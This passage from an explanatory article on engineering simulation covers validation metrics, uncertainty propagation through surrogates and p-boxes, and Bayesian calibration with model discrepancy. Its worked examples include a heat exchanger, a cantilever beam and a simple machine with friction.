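The analyst wants to know the model error. She doesn't know the other three errors, but she can estimate how large each is likely to be, as a standard uncertainty of roughly one standard deviation. The numerical uncertainty u_num comes from mesh refinement. She finds the input uncertainty u_input by working out how errors in the measured inputs would change S, and the experimenters supply the data uncertainty u_D. If the errors are independent, their squares add up to the square of the validation uncertainty:

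u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

Suppose a simulation of a heat exchanger gives a heat flow of 105 watts and the experiment gives 100, with uncertainties of 1 watt for the numerics, 3 for the inputs and 2 for the data. Then E = 5 watts and u_val = √(1 + 9 + 4) = 3.7 watts. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the model error lies within E ± 2u_val with a probability of about 95 percent. The first row of the table shows this range, and the other two rows use the same heat flows with different uncertainties.

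| Experiment | u_num | u_input | u_D | u_val | E | Range for the model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.7 | 5 | −2.5 to 12.5 |
| Poorer sensors | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6.8 | 5 | −8.6 to 18.6 |
| Better experiment, finer mesh | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 5 | 2.6 to 7.4 |

In the first row, the comparison error is larger than the validation uncertainty, which suggests that the model overpredicts, although the range still includes zero. The second row has the same model and the same comparison error, but the validation uncertainty is now larger than the error. An engineer who accepts any model whose comparison error is within the validation uncertainty would reject this one when the sensors are good and accept it when they are poor.

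NASA suggests, as a first step, that a model can be presumed valid if its uncertainty band significantly overlaps with that of the data. This test is easier to pass when the bands are wide. NASA adds that statistical tests are more reliable, and that a demanding criterion could fail a model that looks fine at a glance.

*On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2020) stresses that the V&V 20 procedure estimates the model error without setting a limit on it. The tolerance has to come from the intended use. If the designer of the heat exchanger can accept an error of 10 watts in either direction, she can require the whole range to fit within that tolerance. A model can then fail because the data are poor, and neither of the first two rows meets the requirement. The third row does, even though its range excludes zero, so that model is accurate enough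 for her purpose despite almost certainly having some error.

Oberkampf and colleagues take a similar view of numerical error. They say that large error estimates allow only weak conclusions, and they would draw none without an estimate of the mesh error.

The simple formula fails when the errors aren't independent. For example, experimenters usually calculate a heat flow from the fluid's flow rate and temperature change, and the analyst often uses the same flow rate as an input to the simulation. If the flow meter reads high, S and D may both rise, and part of the error cancels out of E. ASME gives separate procedures for such shared errors. It also covers experiments in which the "measured" value itself comes from a model, such as the heat reaching the wall of a duct carrying combustion gas.

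### When the result is a distribution

Concrete walls from the same mould fail at different loads, so a good model should predict how the loads vary as well as their average. The area metric measures the gap between the predicted and observed distributions. Let F(x) be the predicted fraction of walls that fail at or below load x, and G(x) the fraction that did so in the tests. The metric is the area between the two curves:

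d = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

Suppose four walls fail at 97, 99, 101 and 103 kilonewtons and a model predicts 98, 102, 106 and 110, each with equal probability. For two lists of the same length, the area d is the average gap between values of the same rank. The gaps here are 1, 3, 5 and 7, so d is 4 kilonewtons. A second model predicts 94, 98, 102 and 106. Its average equals the test average, but d is still 2 kilonewtons because its predictions vary more than the measurements. With one prediction and one measurement, d is the absolute value of E.

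Its main advantage is that it gives an error in the units of the quantity itself, which an engineer can compare with a tolerance. It also works with very few tests, although it then exaggerates the error, which is at least safer than understating it. If real failure loads vary with a standard deviation of 4 kilonewtons and the model predicts this distribution perfectly, a single test will give a d of 4.5 kilonewtons on average. A more serious drawback is that d is an average, so it can be small even when the model makes a large error in rare cases. If a model is right about 999 walls in 1,000 and overestimates the strength of the weakest by 50 kilonewtons, d is only 0.05 kilonewtons, though the failure of that wall may sink the platform.

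A hypothesis test checks whether the difference between model and data is larger than chance would explain. It has a known rate of false alarms and leaves less room for judgement than a graph. In its usual form, however, the result depends heavily on the amount of data. Suppose the scatter between tests is 10 kilonewtons. With four tests, the average has a standard error of 5 kilonewtons, so a model that is off by 8 will usually pass at the 5 percent level. With 10,000 tests, the standard error is 0.1 kilonewtons, and a model that is off by a harmless 0.5 will almost certainly fail. *Model Validation and Prediction*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2012 report, describes a better version, which tests whether the difference exceeds the tolerance. The tester should then presume that it does until the data show otherwise. Otherwise, a model tested against little data will again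 tend to pass.

A Bayes factor compares two explanations of the data by dividing the probability of the measurement if the model is exact by its probability if the model has some error. *Validation of the thermal challenge problem using Bayesian Belief Networks*, another Sandia report, uses a Bayes factor as its validation metric and includes uncertainty in the measurements, the physical properties and the model. Unlike an ordinary hypothesis test, a Bayes factor can count as evidence for a model, and very poor data bring it close to 1, which supports neither explanation.

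A drawback of the Bayes factor is that the analyst has to state in advance which errors she considers plausible. For the heat exchanger with the original sensors, if she expects model errors with a standard deviation of about 5 watts, the Bayes factor is 0.94, very slightly against the model. If she allows for errors of about 50 watts, it rises to 5.5 in the model's favour on the same data, because the second alternative puts most of its probability on large errors that didn't occur. Roy and Oberkampf leave out both hypothesis tests and Bayes factors because they want a metric that gives a distance.

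A metric in physical units, such as watts or kilonewtons, seems the right choice for deciding whether an error is tolerable, since significance levels and Bayes factors have no such units. Maupin, Swiler and Porter (2019), in *Validation Metrics for Deterministic and Probabilistic Data*, also find that metrics for probabilistic data tend to be harder to interpret than those with a direct physical meaning. Bayes factors are more useful for choosing between two models.

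The choice of method can affect the decision. Sandia gave several teams the same problem, which was to validate a heat-transfer model and then estimate the probability that a device would exceed a regulatory limit. Hills, Dowding and Swiler report in *Thermal challenge problem* that every approach predicted the device would fail to meet the requirement, but the estimated probabilities varied by a factor of ten. The teams also differed in how they described the material and whether they used the data to improve the model, so the metrics account for only part of the spread.

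### From tested points to a domain

A successful comparison under one set of conditions is only what NASA calls "point validation". V&V 20 covers only this kind of validation, as Hills explains in *Overview of ASME V&V 20-2009 standard for verification and validation* (2010).

Engineers establish a domain of validation by varying the inputs and repeating the comparison, including under abnormal and emergency conditions. NASA defines the domain as the region that encloses every point at which the model agreed with its referent. It requires the team to document this region so that later users can check whether their case falls inside it. In favourable cases, the tests span everything the system does. NASA's example is a model of the electric current from the International Space Station's solar arrays. Other parts of the station often shade the arrays, and the model uses simplified geometry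 and leaves out most reflected light, but engineers could compare it with telemetry and video from the station in orbit.

There are usually gaps between the points, and engineers have to assume that the error changes gradually across them. Roy and Oberkampf make this assumption explicit for a rocket nozzle with hypothetical test data. At pressures of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 megapascals, the area metric for the thrust is 23.0, 25.0, 24.0, 26.2 and 28.8 newtons. They fit a straight line through these values and add a margin for the scatter around it. They use the line to estimate the error beyond the tested pressures, but it works equally well between them. At 2.25 megapascals it gives 26.0 newtons, and the 95 percent margin adds 3.9, so an engineer would allow for a model error of about 30 newtons.

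A line drawn between two tested points cannot reveal a change in the physics between them. The air flow over a missile may be smooth at one tested speed and turbulent at the next. A model could predict the heating correctly at both speeds but place the transition at the wrong speed, causing large errors in between. To choose test points well, engineers have to know where such changes are likely.

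The region can also be much smaller than a list of tested ranges suggests. If a team starts from a central case and varies one of two inputs at a time, up and down, the tested points form a diamond that covers half of the rectangle defined by the two ranges. With ten inputs, the corresponding shape fills less than one three-millionth of the box defined by the ten ranges. If the team then calls the whole box validated, it is claiming agreement for combinations of inputs far from any it tested.

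Oberkampf and colleagues recommend running some experiments just outside the domain where the team trusts the model, to find out where it stops being accurate enough. They consider it about as important to know where a model is questionable as where it is acceptable. Schedules, budgets, safety rules and treaties usually prevent a full survey, so teams often estimate the boundary from expert opinion or from the point at which the predictions of rival models begin to differ. If a prediction outside the domain later proves correct in operation, NASA allows the team to extend the domain to include it.

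## How do uncertain inputs become an uncertain prediction?

A good validation experiment includes measurements of the inputs. An engineer predicting how a product will behave in service can't rely on such measurements, because the loads haven't occurred yet and the material varies from batch to batch. Instead, she lists the inputs that might matter and describes the uncertainty in each. She then propagates these uncertainties, which means running the model with many combinations of inputs to see how the quantity of interest varies. Finally, she works out which inputs cause most of the variation.

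*A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing* (Roy and Oberkampf, 2011) advises treating every input as uncertain unless there is strong evidence that its uncertainty barely affects the results. Descriptions of that uncertainty come from measurements, other models or experts. NASA ranks the quality of input data from "notional", an uninformed guess, up to "measured", and holds that an input taken from another model is no more credible than that model. Small samples typically understate how much a quantity varies. NASA gives the example of a driver who times a journey on a few sunny days and misses the effect of rain.

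Where there are no data, the engineer can ask an expert to estimate, for example, a load that will be exceeded in service only one time in twenty. Such judgements are prone to bias, so the statistician O'Hagan recommends following a recognised protocol designed to reduce it.

### A beam with four uncertain inputs

A cantilever is a beam fixed at one end, like a diving board. A load P on the free end moves the tip by

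δ = PL³/(3EI)

where L is the length, E the stiffness of the material and I the second moment of area, which depends on the shape of the cross-section. Suppose the best values of the inputs give a deflection of 4.00 mm. The table shows how much each input's uncertainty, expressed as one standard deviation, adds to the uncertainty in the result.

| Input | Uncertainty | Effect on deflection | Share of variance |
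|---|---|---|---|
| Load P | 5% | 5% | 42% |
| Length L | 1% | 3% | 15% |
| Material stiffness E | 3% | 3% | 15% |
| Second moment of area I | 4% | 4% | 27% |

The formula cubes the length, so an error of 1 percent in L changes the deflection by about 3 percent. If the errors are small and independent, their squares add up:

√(5² + 3² + 3² + 4²) = √59 = 7.7 percent

The prediction is therefore 4.00 mm with a standard deviation of 0.31 mm. The load accounts for 42 percent (25/59) of the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Measuring the load perfectly would reduce the uncertainty from 7.7 to 5.8 percent, while knowing E perfectly would reduce it only to 7.1 percent.

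These shares are examples of Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. The first-order index of an input X is

S = variance of (the mean of Y for a given X) / variance of Y

where Y is the output. To compute it, the analyst holds X at one value, averages Y over all the other inputs, and sees how much that average changes as X varies. For the beam, the four indices add up to almost 1, but they fall short of 1 when inputs interact. Suppose the load may sit to the left or right of the beam's centre line with equal probability, and twists the beam by an amount proportional to the load times the offset. Knowing the load alone leaves the expected twist at zero, so the load's first-order index is zero however uncertain it is. The total index measures the share of the variance that remains, on average, once the analyst knows every other input. For a load with an uncertainty of 50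 percent, it is 0.2. An engineer who looked only at first-order indices would wrongly treat the load as fixed.

For a simulation with no simple formula, a common method for estimating both indices takes about N × (d + 2) runs, where d is the number of inputs and N is often 1,000 or more. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) warns that so many runs can be impractical for large engineering problems. The indices also describe the model rather than the beam, so NASA asks whether the model's sensitivities match those of the real system.

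The sum of squares relies on the inputs being independent, which analysts often assume without evidence. In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) multiplies two quantities whose individual distributions are fully known. If they are independent, the product exceeds 14 with a probability of 6.5 percent. If their relationship is unknown, the probability could be anywhere from zero to 25 percent. Trying every correlation coefficient from −1 to +1 does not generally reveal the full range, because correlation captures only a limited kind of dependence.

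### The cost of rare failures

Engineers usually propagate uncertainty through a simulation by Monte Carlo sampling. The computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, runs the model, records the result and repeats. Estimating an average this way takes few runs; with 100 runs of the beam model, the standard error of the mean deflection is less than 1 percent.

Failure probabilities are much more expensive. If a fraction p of all possible cases fail, the relative standard error of the estimate after N runs is

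√((1 − p)/(pN))

For p = 1/10,000, a typical error of 10 percent requires about a million runs. The engineer needs to see about 100 failures, since a count of 100 typically varies by about 10. The estimate will still be off by more than 10 percent about one time in three. If each run takes an hour, a million runs take 114 years of computing. With only 10,000 runs, there is a 37 percent chance of seeing no failures.

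Some methods steer the samples towards failure. Subset simulation replaces an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 with four stages of about 1 in 10 each, and starts each stage from the samples that passed the previous one. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, a review by Bousquet (2024), gives the lowest achievable variance for such methods, which implies roughly 900 runs at best for the same accuracy. The review adds that generating the samples for each stage can increase the number of runs dramatically, which is why many engineers replace the model itself with a surrogate.

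### Surrogates and the error they add

A surrogate is a fast approximation of the slow model, fitted to a limited number of its runs. The engineer might run the simulation 200 times, fit a surrogate to the results and then draw her million samples from the surrogate.

A Gaussian process, also known as kriging, treats the output as an unknown smooth function whose values at nearby inputs are correlated. Suppose that, before any runs, the engineer expects a deflection of 4.0 mm with a standard deviation of 0.3 mm, and that one run then gives 4.4 mm. At another input, whose output has a correlation of ρ with that of the run, the surrogate predicts

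4.0 + 0.4ρ mm, with a standard deviation of 0.3√(1 − ρ²) mm

Close to the run, where ρ is 0.99, the prediction is 4.40 ± 0.04 mm. Further away, where ρ is 0.6, it is 4.24 ± 0.24 mm, and very far away it returns to 4.0 ± 0.3 mm. The standard deviation indicates where another run would help most. *AK-MCS-C2* (2026) describes a common procedure that uses this. The surrogate sorts a large random sample into safe and failed cases, and the algorithm picks the case most informative about the boundary between them. It runs the slow model on that case, refits the surrogate and repeats, typically until the estimate settles.

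A polynomial chaos expansion, which has nothing to do with chaotic flows, writes the output as a sum of polynomials in the inputs. If each z is the number of standard deviations by which an input differs from its best value, the expansion for the beam begins

δ ≈ 4.00 × (1 + 0.05z_P + 0.03z_L − 0.03z_E − 0.04z_I + …)

Later terms represent curvature and interactions. The polynomials are uncorrelated, so once they are scaled to unit variance, the squares of their coefficients add up to the variance of the output. The same coefficients give the Sobol' indices without further runs. The terms shown here again attribute 42 percent of the variance to the load. The drawback is that the number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of inputs. A third-degree expansion has 35 coefficients for four inputs and 5,456 for thirty. Roy and Oberkampf think the method can save many runs when there are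 fewer than five or ten inputs, but consider ordinary sampling more robust when there are more or when the inputs are correlated.

Either kind of surrogate can be badly wrong about rare failures. In a 30-input problem from *A Kriging-HDMR-based surrogate model with sample pool-free active learning strategy* (2025), the estimated failure probability was zero until the surrogate had been trained on about 245 runs. The estimate eventually reached 4.65 to 4.90 in 10,000, within about 6 percent of the Monte Carlo reference. An engineer who stopped once the estimate seemed stable could have stopped at zero. In another problem from the paper, an established method's estimate was off by 9.67 percent on average, although its coefficient of variation, a measure of sampling scatter, was only 1.47 percent. Drawing more samples from a surrogate reduces the scatter but not the surrogate's own error.

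Small errors in a surrogate also matter more for failures than for averages. Suppose the beam fails if it deflects by more than 5 mm. With lognormal inputs, the probability of failure is about 1 in 540. A surrogate that underestimates the deflection by 2 percent near the limit would put it at 1 in 1,300. Bousquet concludes that it is still hard to guarantee the accuracy of a failure probability computed with a surrogate well enough to certify it. Many methods are proven to approach the true value as the number of runs grows, but this is little help when only a few hundred runs are feasible.

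### Keeping ignorance apart from variability

Sometimes the engineer knows only that an input lies within a range. Ferson asked a mailing list of risk analysts what can be said about the product of two numbers, one between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. About two-thirds of the 55 who replied gave the interval from 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third preferred a probabilistic approach, and most of these gave each number a uniform distribution, in which every value in the range is equally likely. If the numbers are also independent, the product has only a 2.6 percent chance of exceeding 0.18. Nothing in the problem supports that figure, and the product might always exceed 0.18.

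The same choice makes a large difference for the beam. If the engineer knows only that each input is within two of the table's standard deviations of its best value, the deflection can be anywhere from 2.96 to 5.40 mm. The sum of squares gives a two-standard-deviation range of only 3.39 to 4.61 mm, because that calculation relies on the errors partly cancelling.

Intervals alone are too crude when some inputs vary at random. A probability box, or p-box, combines intervals with probability distributions. Suppose the load on the beam varies from day to day by 5 percent, following a lognormal distribution, and the engineer knows L and E exactly. The beam is sealed inside a wall, so she knows only that I is within 15 percent of the value on the drawing. She picks a value of I, samples many loads, and plots the fraction of days on which the deflection stays below each level. She repeats this for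 other values of I, and the outermost curves form the p-box. Their slope shows how much the load varies, and the gap between them shows how uncertain she is about I.

At 5 mm, the curves range from 88.7 percent to almost 100 percent. Roy and Oberkampf give the example of a requirement that the deflection be below 5 mm with a probability of 95 percent. She can't guarantee that here, because the lowest curve is below 95 percent. If she had instead given *I* a uniform distribution and sampled it together with the load, she would have calculated a probability of 99.2 percent and accepted the beam. But that figure is an average over all the beams that might be in the wall, and only one of them is actually there.

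For a factory that makes thousands of such beams, differences in I from one beam to the next would be variability, so the right description depends on the question. NASA urges caution before calling an uncertainty aleatory. That label usually makes the calculation easier, but the results can be very misleading if it is wrong.

The shape of a distribution can be uncertain too. For the original beam with four uncertain inputs, a normal distribution of deflections gives a failure probability of about 1 in 1,800, compared with 1 in 540 for the lognormal one. If the engineer trusts only the mean and standard deviation, the failure probability could be as high as 8.6 percent. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains* (2025) describes a search for the highest and lowest failure probabilities consistent with such partial information.

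Bayesian statisticians, who use probability to express degrees of belief, deny that ignorance needs separate mathematics. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. They also argue that a set of test problems researchers devised for this debate doesn't reflect what experts can realistically provide. Intervals also have an oddly sharp cutoff, so a value of I that is 14.9 percent too low counts as possible, while one that is 15.1 percent too low counts as impossible.

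A Bayesian can also keep the variability of the load separate from ignorance of I. If every value of I in the range is equally likely, there is about a 6 percent chance that the beam in the wall fails the requirement. This probability is more useful than the p-box for deciding whether to open the wall. But it depends on the uniform distribution, and would be 12 percent if I were equally likely to be anywhere in the lower half of the range. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) point out that the few statements an expert makes do not determine a unique distribution, and that the usual practice of fitting a standard curve leaves out the other distributions that fit those statements.

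For safety decisions, the p-box seems the better starting point because it shows whether the verdict depends on a distribution that no evidence supports. However, it takes more computation because each value of I requires its own set of samples. *Structural reliability analysis for p-boxes using multi-level meta-models* (Schöbi and Sudret, 2017) uses Gaussian-process surrogates to reduce the number of runs.

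### What the calculation leaves out

Propagation covers only the listed inputs. If the clamp at the fixed end can work loose, the beam may deflect far more than any sample predicts, because the formula assumes a rigid clamp. According to Roy and Oberkampf, assumptions about the surroundings and about damage or misuse are among the hardest sources of uncertainty to identify. NASA recommends recording any significant effects, scenarios and environments that the analysis left out, which at least lets a reviewer spot a gap.

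Propagation also takes the model's equations as given. Roy and Oberkampf show how much this can matter in an example with invented measurements. Air in a hypersonic wind tunnel must stay above 80 kelvin, or it may condense and damage the object under test. A single simulation gives 85.3 kelvin. The supply temperature varies from run to run, and the effective radius of the tunnel is known only to lie between 0.13 and 0.14 metres. They sample 100 supply temperatures for each of ten radii and find that the probability of falling below 80 kelvin is at most about 3 percent, which meets their requirement of 95 percent confidence.

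Roy and Oberkampf then widen the p-box on both sides by 3.27 kelvin for model error, estimated from the mismatch with the invented measurements, and by 0.86 kelvin for numerical error. The probability of condensation could now be as high as 34 percent, so the tunnel no longer meets the requirement. They add the two amounts directly because they regard numerical error as a constant bias rather than a random error. ASME's V&V 20 instead sums the squares, a practice they call "unfounded".

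In limited testing, model error was a dominant part of the total uncertainty, even for relatively accurate models. Some of this error is model discrepancy, which no choice of parameter values can remove. Leaving out this discrepancy makes a system look safer than it is in any comparison with a limit, including the ratio of margin to uncertainty that the US nuclear weapons laboratories use.

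## What does fitting a model to data achieve, and what can it hide?

Engineers often cannot measure an input directly, such as how strongly a thin barrier layer slows diffusion inside a mirror. But they can heat the mirror, measure how much light it still reflects, and look for the input value that makes the simulation agree with that measurement. This process, called calibration, can also hide a flaw in the model. In the falling-ball example, a false value for gravity hid the missing air resistance.

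*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) distinguishes physical parameters, such as the stiffness of a steel, from tuning parameters, which engineers adjust only to make the model fit. Only a physical parameter has a true value outside the model. Engineers may use its fitted value in other models and under other conditions, where an error can do more harm.

### A framework that allows for a wrong model

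Traditionally, engineers adjusted the parameters by ad hoc methods until the output looked right, then treated the fitted values as known. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a method that keeps track of the remaining uncertainty in the parameters and tries to correct the model's own errors. They illustrated it with data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia. Their equation for a measurement z under known conditions x is

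z(x) = ρ η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here η(x, θ) is the simulation output, and θ is the set of unknown parameters at their best values. The scale factor ρ allows for a model whose output is always, say, 10 percent too high. The model discrepancy δ(x) is the remaining difference between reality and the scaled output, and it can change with the conditions. The last term, ε, is the random measurement error.

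The discrepancy is an unknown function, so Kennedy and O'Hagan give it a Gaussian-process prior, the same mathematics used for surrogates. Before seeing any data, the analyst states how large she expects the discrepancy to be and how quickly she expects it to change with x. If the simulation is slow, she gives η a Gaussian-process prior too and fits it to a limited number of runs.

Bayes' rule then combines these priors with the data. For each candidate θ, the analyst subtracts the scaled model output from the measurements, which leaves a list of differences r. If θ is right, r contains only discrepancy and measurement error, both with known covariances, which she collects in a matrix Σ. The posterior probability of θ is

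posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp(−½ rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r) / √|Σ|

The exponent is a sum of squares adjusted for the correlations between the differences. With one or two parameters, she can evaluate this on a grid. With more, she uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each combination of values about as often as its posterior probability implies. To predict a new measurement, she adds the discrepancy to the scaled model output for each combination visited, then averages the results.

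### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) tested this framework on an example small enough to check by hand. A machine turns effort x into work. The model says that the work is θx, where θ is the machine's efficiency without losses. Its true value is 0.65, but the real machine loses some work to friction and produces

0.65x / (1 + x/20)

Suppose an engineer measures the work perfectly at efforts of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and gets 0.619, 1.182, 1.696 and 2.167. Ignoring the discrepancy, she fits θ by least squares:

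θ = Σxz / Σx² = 16.74/30 = 0.558

The fitted value of θ is 14 percent below the true efficiency because fitting lowered it to account for friction, which the model omits. At an effort of 10, the fitted model predicts 5.58 units of work, 29 percent more than the 4.33 the machine delivers. With the true efficiency, the model would predict 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 units, which is 50 percent too high. The wrong value of θ gives a better prediction because it partly compensates for the missing friction, so a better prediction does not prove that the parameter is closer to its true value.

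More data do not help. O'Hagan gives estimates from noisy measurements spread evenly over three ranges of effort, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Measurements | Efforts 0.1 to 2 | Efforts 0.1 to 4 | Efforts 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
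| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the last column, the true value is 5 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and 17 standard deviations from it with 91. The estimate converges to a different wrong value in each range of efforts, because friction takes a larger share of the work at higher efforts. An engineer can look for this problem by fitting the model separately to low and high efforts. A physical constant should not depend on where it is measured, so a difference between the two estimates is a warning about the model.

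O'Hagan's other example is an object that warms up in a hot medium and then cools with it. The model has one parameter for the heating rate and one for the cooling. Fitted to 91 measurements from the early part of the curve, it predicts a peak temperature of 19.4, give or take 1.6, but the true peak is 12.2. Data from a longer period bring the predicted peak and the cooling parameter close to their true values, but the estimated heating rate moves further from its true value of 10, to 12.8, with a standard deviation of only 0.2.

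Sometimes the residuals, the differences between the measurements and the fitted model, reveal the problem. For the four perfect measurements they are +0.061, +0.066, +0.022 and −0.065, which follow a smooth curve rather than scattering randomly. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when residuals show such a pattern. Noise can make the pattern hard to see, and O'Hagan notes that even for this machine it takes many measurements to reveal the curvature.

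### Why data alone cannot separate the two

Adding a discrepancy term creates a new difficulty. Each row of the next table reproduces all four measurements exactly.

| θ | δ(1) | δ(2) | δ(3) | δ(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | +0.119 | +0.182 | +0.196 | +0.167 |
| 0.558 | +0.061 | +0.066 | +0.022 | −0.065 |
| 0.650 | −0.031 | −0.118 | −0.254 | −0.433 |

For any value of θ, some discrepancy can account for the difference between the model's output and the measurements, however many measurements the engineer takes. Statisticians call such a parameter unidentifiable. The scale factor ρ adds to the problem here because only the product ρθ affects the output, so the calculations below set ρ to 1.

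Only the priors can favour one row over another. Suppose the engineer considers every θ equally likely beforehand. She expects a discrepancy centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a correlation of 0.8 between its values at efforts one unit apart, falling exponentially with distance. The four measurements then give θ = 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.07. Reporting this is more honest than stating 0.558 with confidence, but unlimited perfect measurements between 1 and 4 would leave both the estimate and its standard deviation unchanged to two decimals. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) warns that the prior for the discrepancy can affect the estimate no matter how much data arrive. In Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan's own calculations, the posterior also became much broader but still missed the true value.

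The uncertainty in θ also depends on the assumed size of the discrepancy. If the engineer estimates that size from the four measurements, keeping the same correlation, the discrepancy's standard deviation comes out at about 0.08. The uncertainty in θ then shrinks to 0.02, and the true value is six standard deviations from the estimate. The real discrepancy at θ = 0.65 is as large as −0.43, but it looks small in the data because the fitted θ compensates for most of it. *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) found a related weakness in a simulated test, where the data only weakly determined the settings of the discrepancy's Gaussian process even when the researchers supplied the true discrepancy.

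The framework does better at predicting the machine's output within the tested range. At an effort of 2.5, the engineer's version with a standard deviation of 0.3 predicts 1.438, within half a percent of the true 1.444, while the fitted model alone is 3 percent too low. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan also obtained correct predictions within the range of their data. These predictions use the total of model and discrepancy, so the split between the two doesn't matter.

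### What prior knowledge can fix

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only when they used realistic priors based on facts about friction. They required the discrepancy to be zero at zero effort, to have zero slope there, and to slope downwards at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. An engineer could know this without measuring the machine, because friction losses are almost zero at very low effort and grow as the effort increases.

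This works because, if losses vanish at low effort, θ is the limit of work divided by effort as effort goes to zero. The ratios for the four perfect measurements are 0.619, 0.591, 0.565 and 0.542, and a smooth curve through them reaches 0.650 at zero effort. Without the assumption that losses vanish at low effort, there would be no particular reason for the curve's value at zero to equal θ.

Predicting at high effort requires knowledge that more measurements between 1 and 4 would not provide. Far from the data, a Gaussian process returns to its prior, so the prediction is little more than that of the calibrated model with a wider margin. With the engineer's original prior, centred on zero, the prediction at an effort of 10 is 5.4 with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the true value of 4.33 is within two standard deviations. At an effort of 20, the prediction is 10.7 with a standard deviation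 of 1.5, but the machine delivers 6.5, almost three standard deviations away.

Knowing θ and the discrepancy perfectly up to an effort of 4 would still not be enough to extrapolate, because a machine whose gears slip above an effort of 5 would give the same four measurements. O'Hagan says that extrapolation needs good prior knowledge of the discrepancy outside the range of the data, and calls this "seriously challenging".

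### Comparing the remedies

Statisticians have proposed several ways to make the parameter identifiable. The table shows the results of applying some of them to the simple machine, with unlimited perfect data for efforts between 0 and 4. The parameter's true value is 0.65.

| Remedy | What settles the value of θ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Modular fitting | θ explains as much of the data as it can | 0.57 |
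| Orthogonal discrepancy | The discrepancy cannot imitate a change in θ | 0.57 |
| Decomposed discrepancy, default | The average discrepancy is 0 | 0.57 |
| Decomposed discrepancy, informed | The average discrepancy is −0.15 | 0.65 |
| Correction inside the equations | Losses grow with the square of effort | 0.64 |

Modular fitting estimates the unknowns in stages instead of all at once. According to *Elastic Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Model Calibration* (2026), Kennedy and O'Hagan recommended fixing some settings of the surrogate and the discrepancy before estimating θ. *Process Optimization Under Uncertainty for Improving the Bond Quality of Polymer Filaments* (2026), a study of 3D printing, used a simpler version. The researchers calibrated the most influential parameters as if there were no discrepancy, then fitted a surrogate to the remaining difference between model and data. This approach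 is easy to use and can predict well within the tested range, but the estimate of θ has the same bias as in ordinary least squares.

In an orthogonal discrepancy, a method the statistician Plumlee proposed in 2017, the prior rules out any discrepancy that resembles the effect of changing θ. In the simple machine, changing θ adds a multiple of x to the output, so the condition is

∫ δ(x) x dx = 0

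The method makes the answer unique by defining θ as the value that fits best, which for the simple machine is the least-squares value. This definition is reasonable for a tuning parameter, but for a physical parameter it can give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, split the difference between reality and the model into a part that remains at the true θ and a part caused by using the wrong θ. To separate the two parts, the analyst must fix the average of the first in advance. Li and Xiong suggest zero if she knows nothing about it, and for a falling ball they choose a positive value to allow for air resistance. As the table shows, the method works for the simple machine only if she already knows how much work is lost to friction on average.

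A correction can also go inside the model's equations. *Model Discrepancy*, a set of slides on a thin beam, recommends keeping the parts the analyst trusts, such as conservation laws, and putting the uncertainty into the added relations she doesn't trust. Gattiker, in *Quantifying Uncertainty with GPM SA*, describes a related method that adjusts a model as it steps forward in time. For the simple machine, the engineer might replace θx with θx − bx², where b represents friction. For efforts between 0 and 4, this differs from the true law by at most 0.005 units of work. At an effort of 10 it predicts 3.88, which is 10 percent too low and much better than 29 percent too high. But at an effort of 20 it predicts 2.7 instead of 6.5. She cannot tell from the data that the friction law is wrong, because it fits almost perfectly wherever she has measured.

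The engineer can also measure a second quantity. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) lists using several outputs or operating conditions as one way to separate parameters from discrepancy. If all the work lost to friction becomes heat, she can measure the heat and add it to the work, and the total is exactly 0.65x. This seems the best remedy where possible, because it replaces an assumption with a measurement.

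*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) compares five calibration methods on mirrors for machines that print computer chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Heat damages these mirrors, and tests at high temperature are expensive. Li and Xiong used measurements at temperatures up to 400 degrees to fit a simple model of the damage, then predicted the reflectance of mirrors heated to between 400 and 500 degrees. In the model, an undamaged mirror has a reflectance of 0.68.

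| Method | Typical error in reflectance | Measurements inside the 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and O'Hagan | 0.030 | 97.5% |
| Orthogonal discrepancy | 0.023 | 60% |
| Projected calibration | 0.113 | 0% |
| Decomposed discrepancy | 0.028 | 100% |
| Decomposed discrepancy with an extra term | 0.011 | 100% |

Projected calibration defines θ as the best-fitting value. Like the orthogonal method, it gave concentrated estimates of the parameters, but the intervals from both methods missed the results for many or all of the hot mirrors. The original framework made larger errors than the orthogonal method, but its stated uncertainty reflected them better. Li and Xiong's method, which adds a term for effects that don't grow in proportion to the error in θ, was the most accurate. They attribute its success to better estimates of the physical parameters, but the evidence for this is indirect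 because the true values for these mirrors are unknown.

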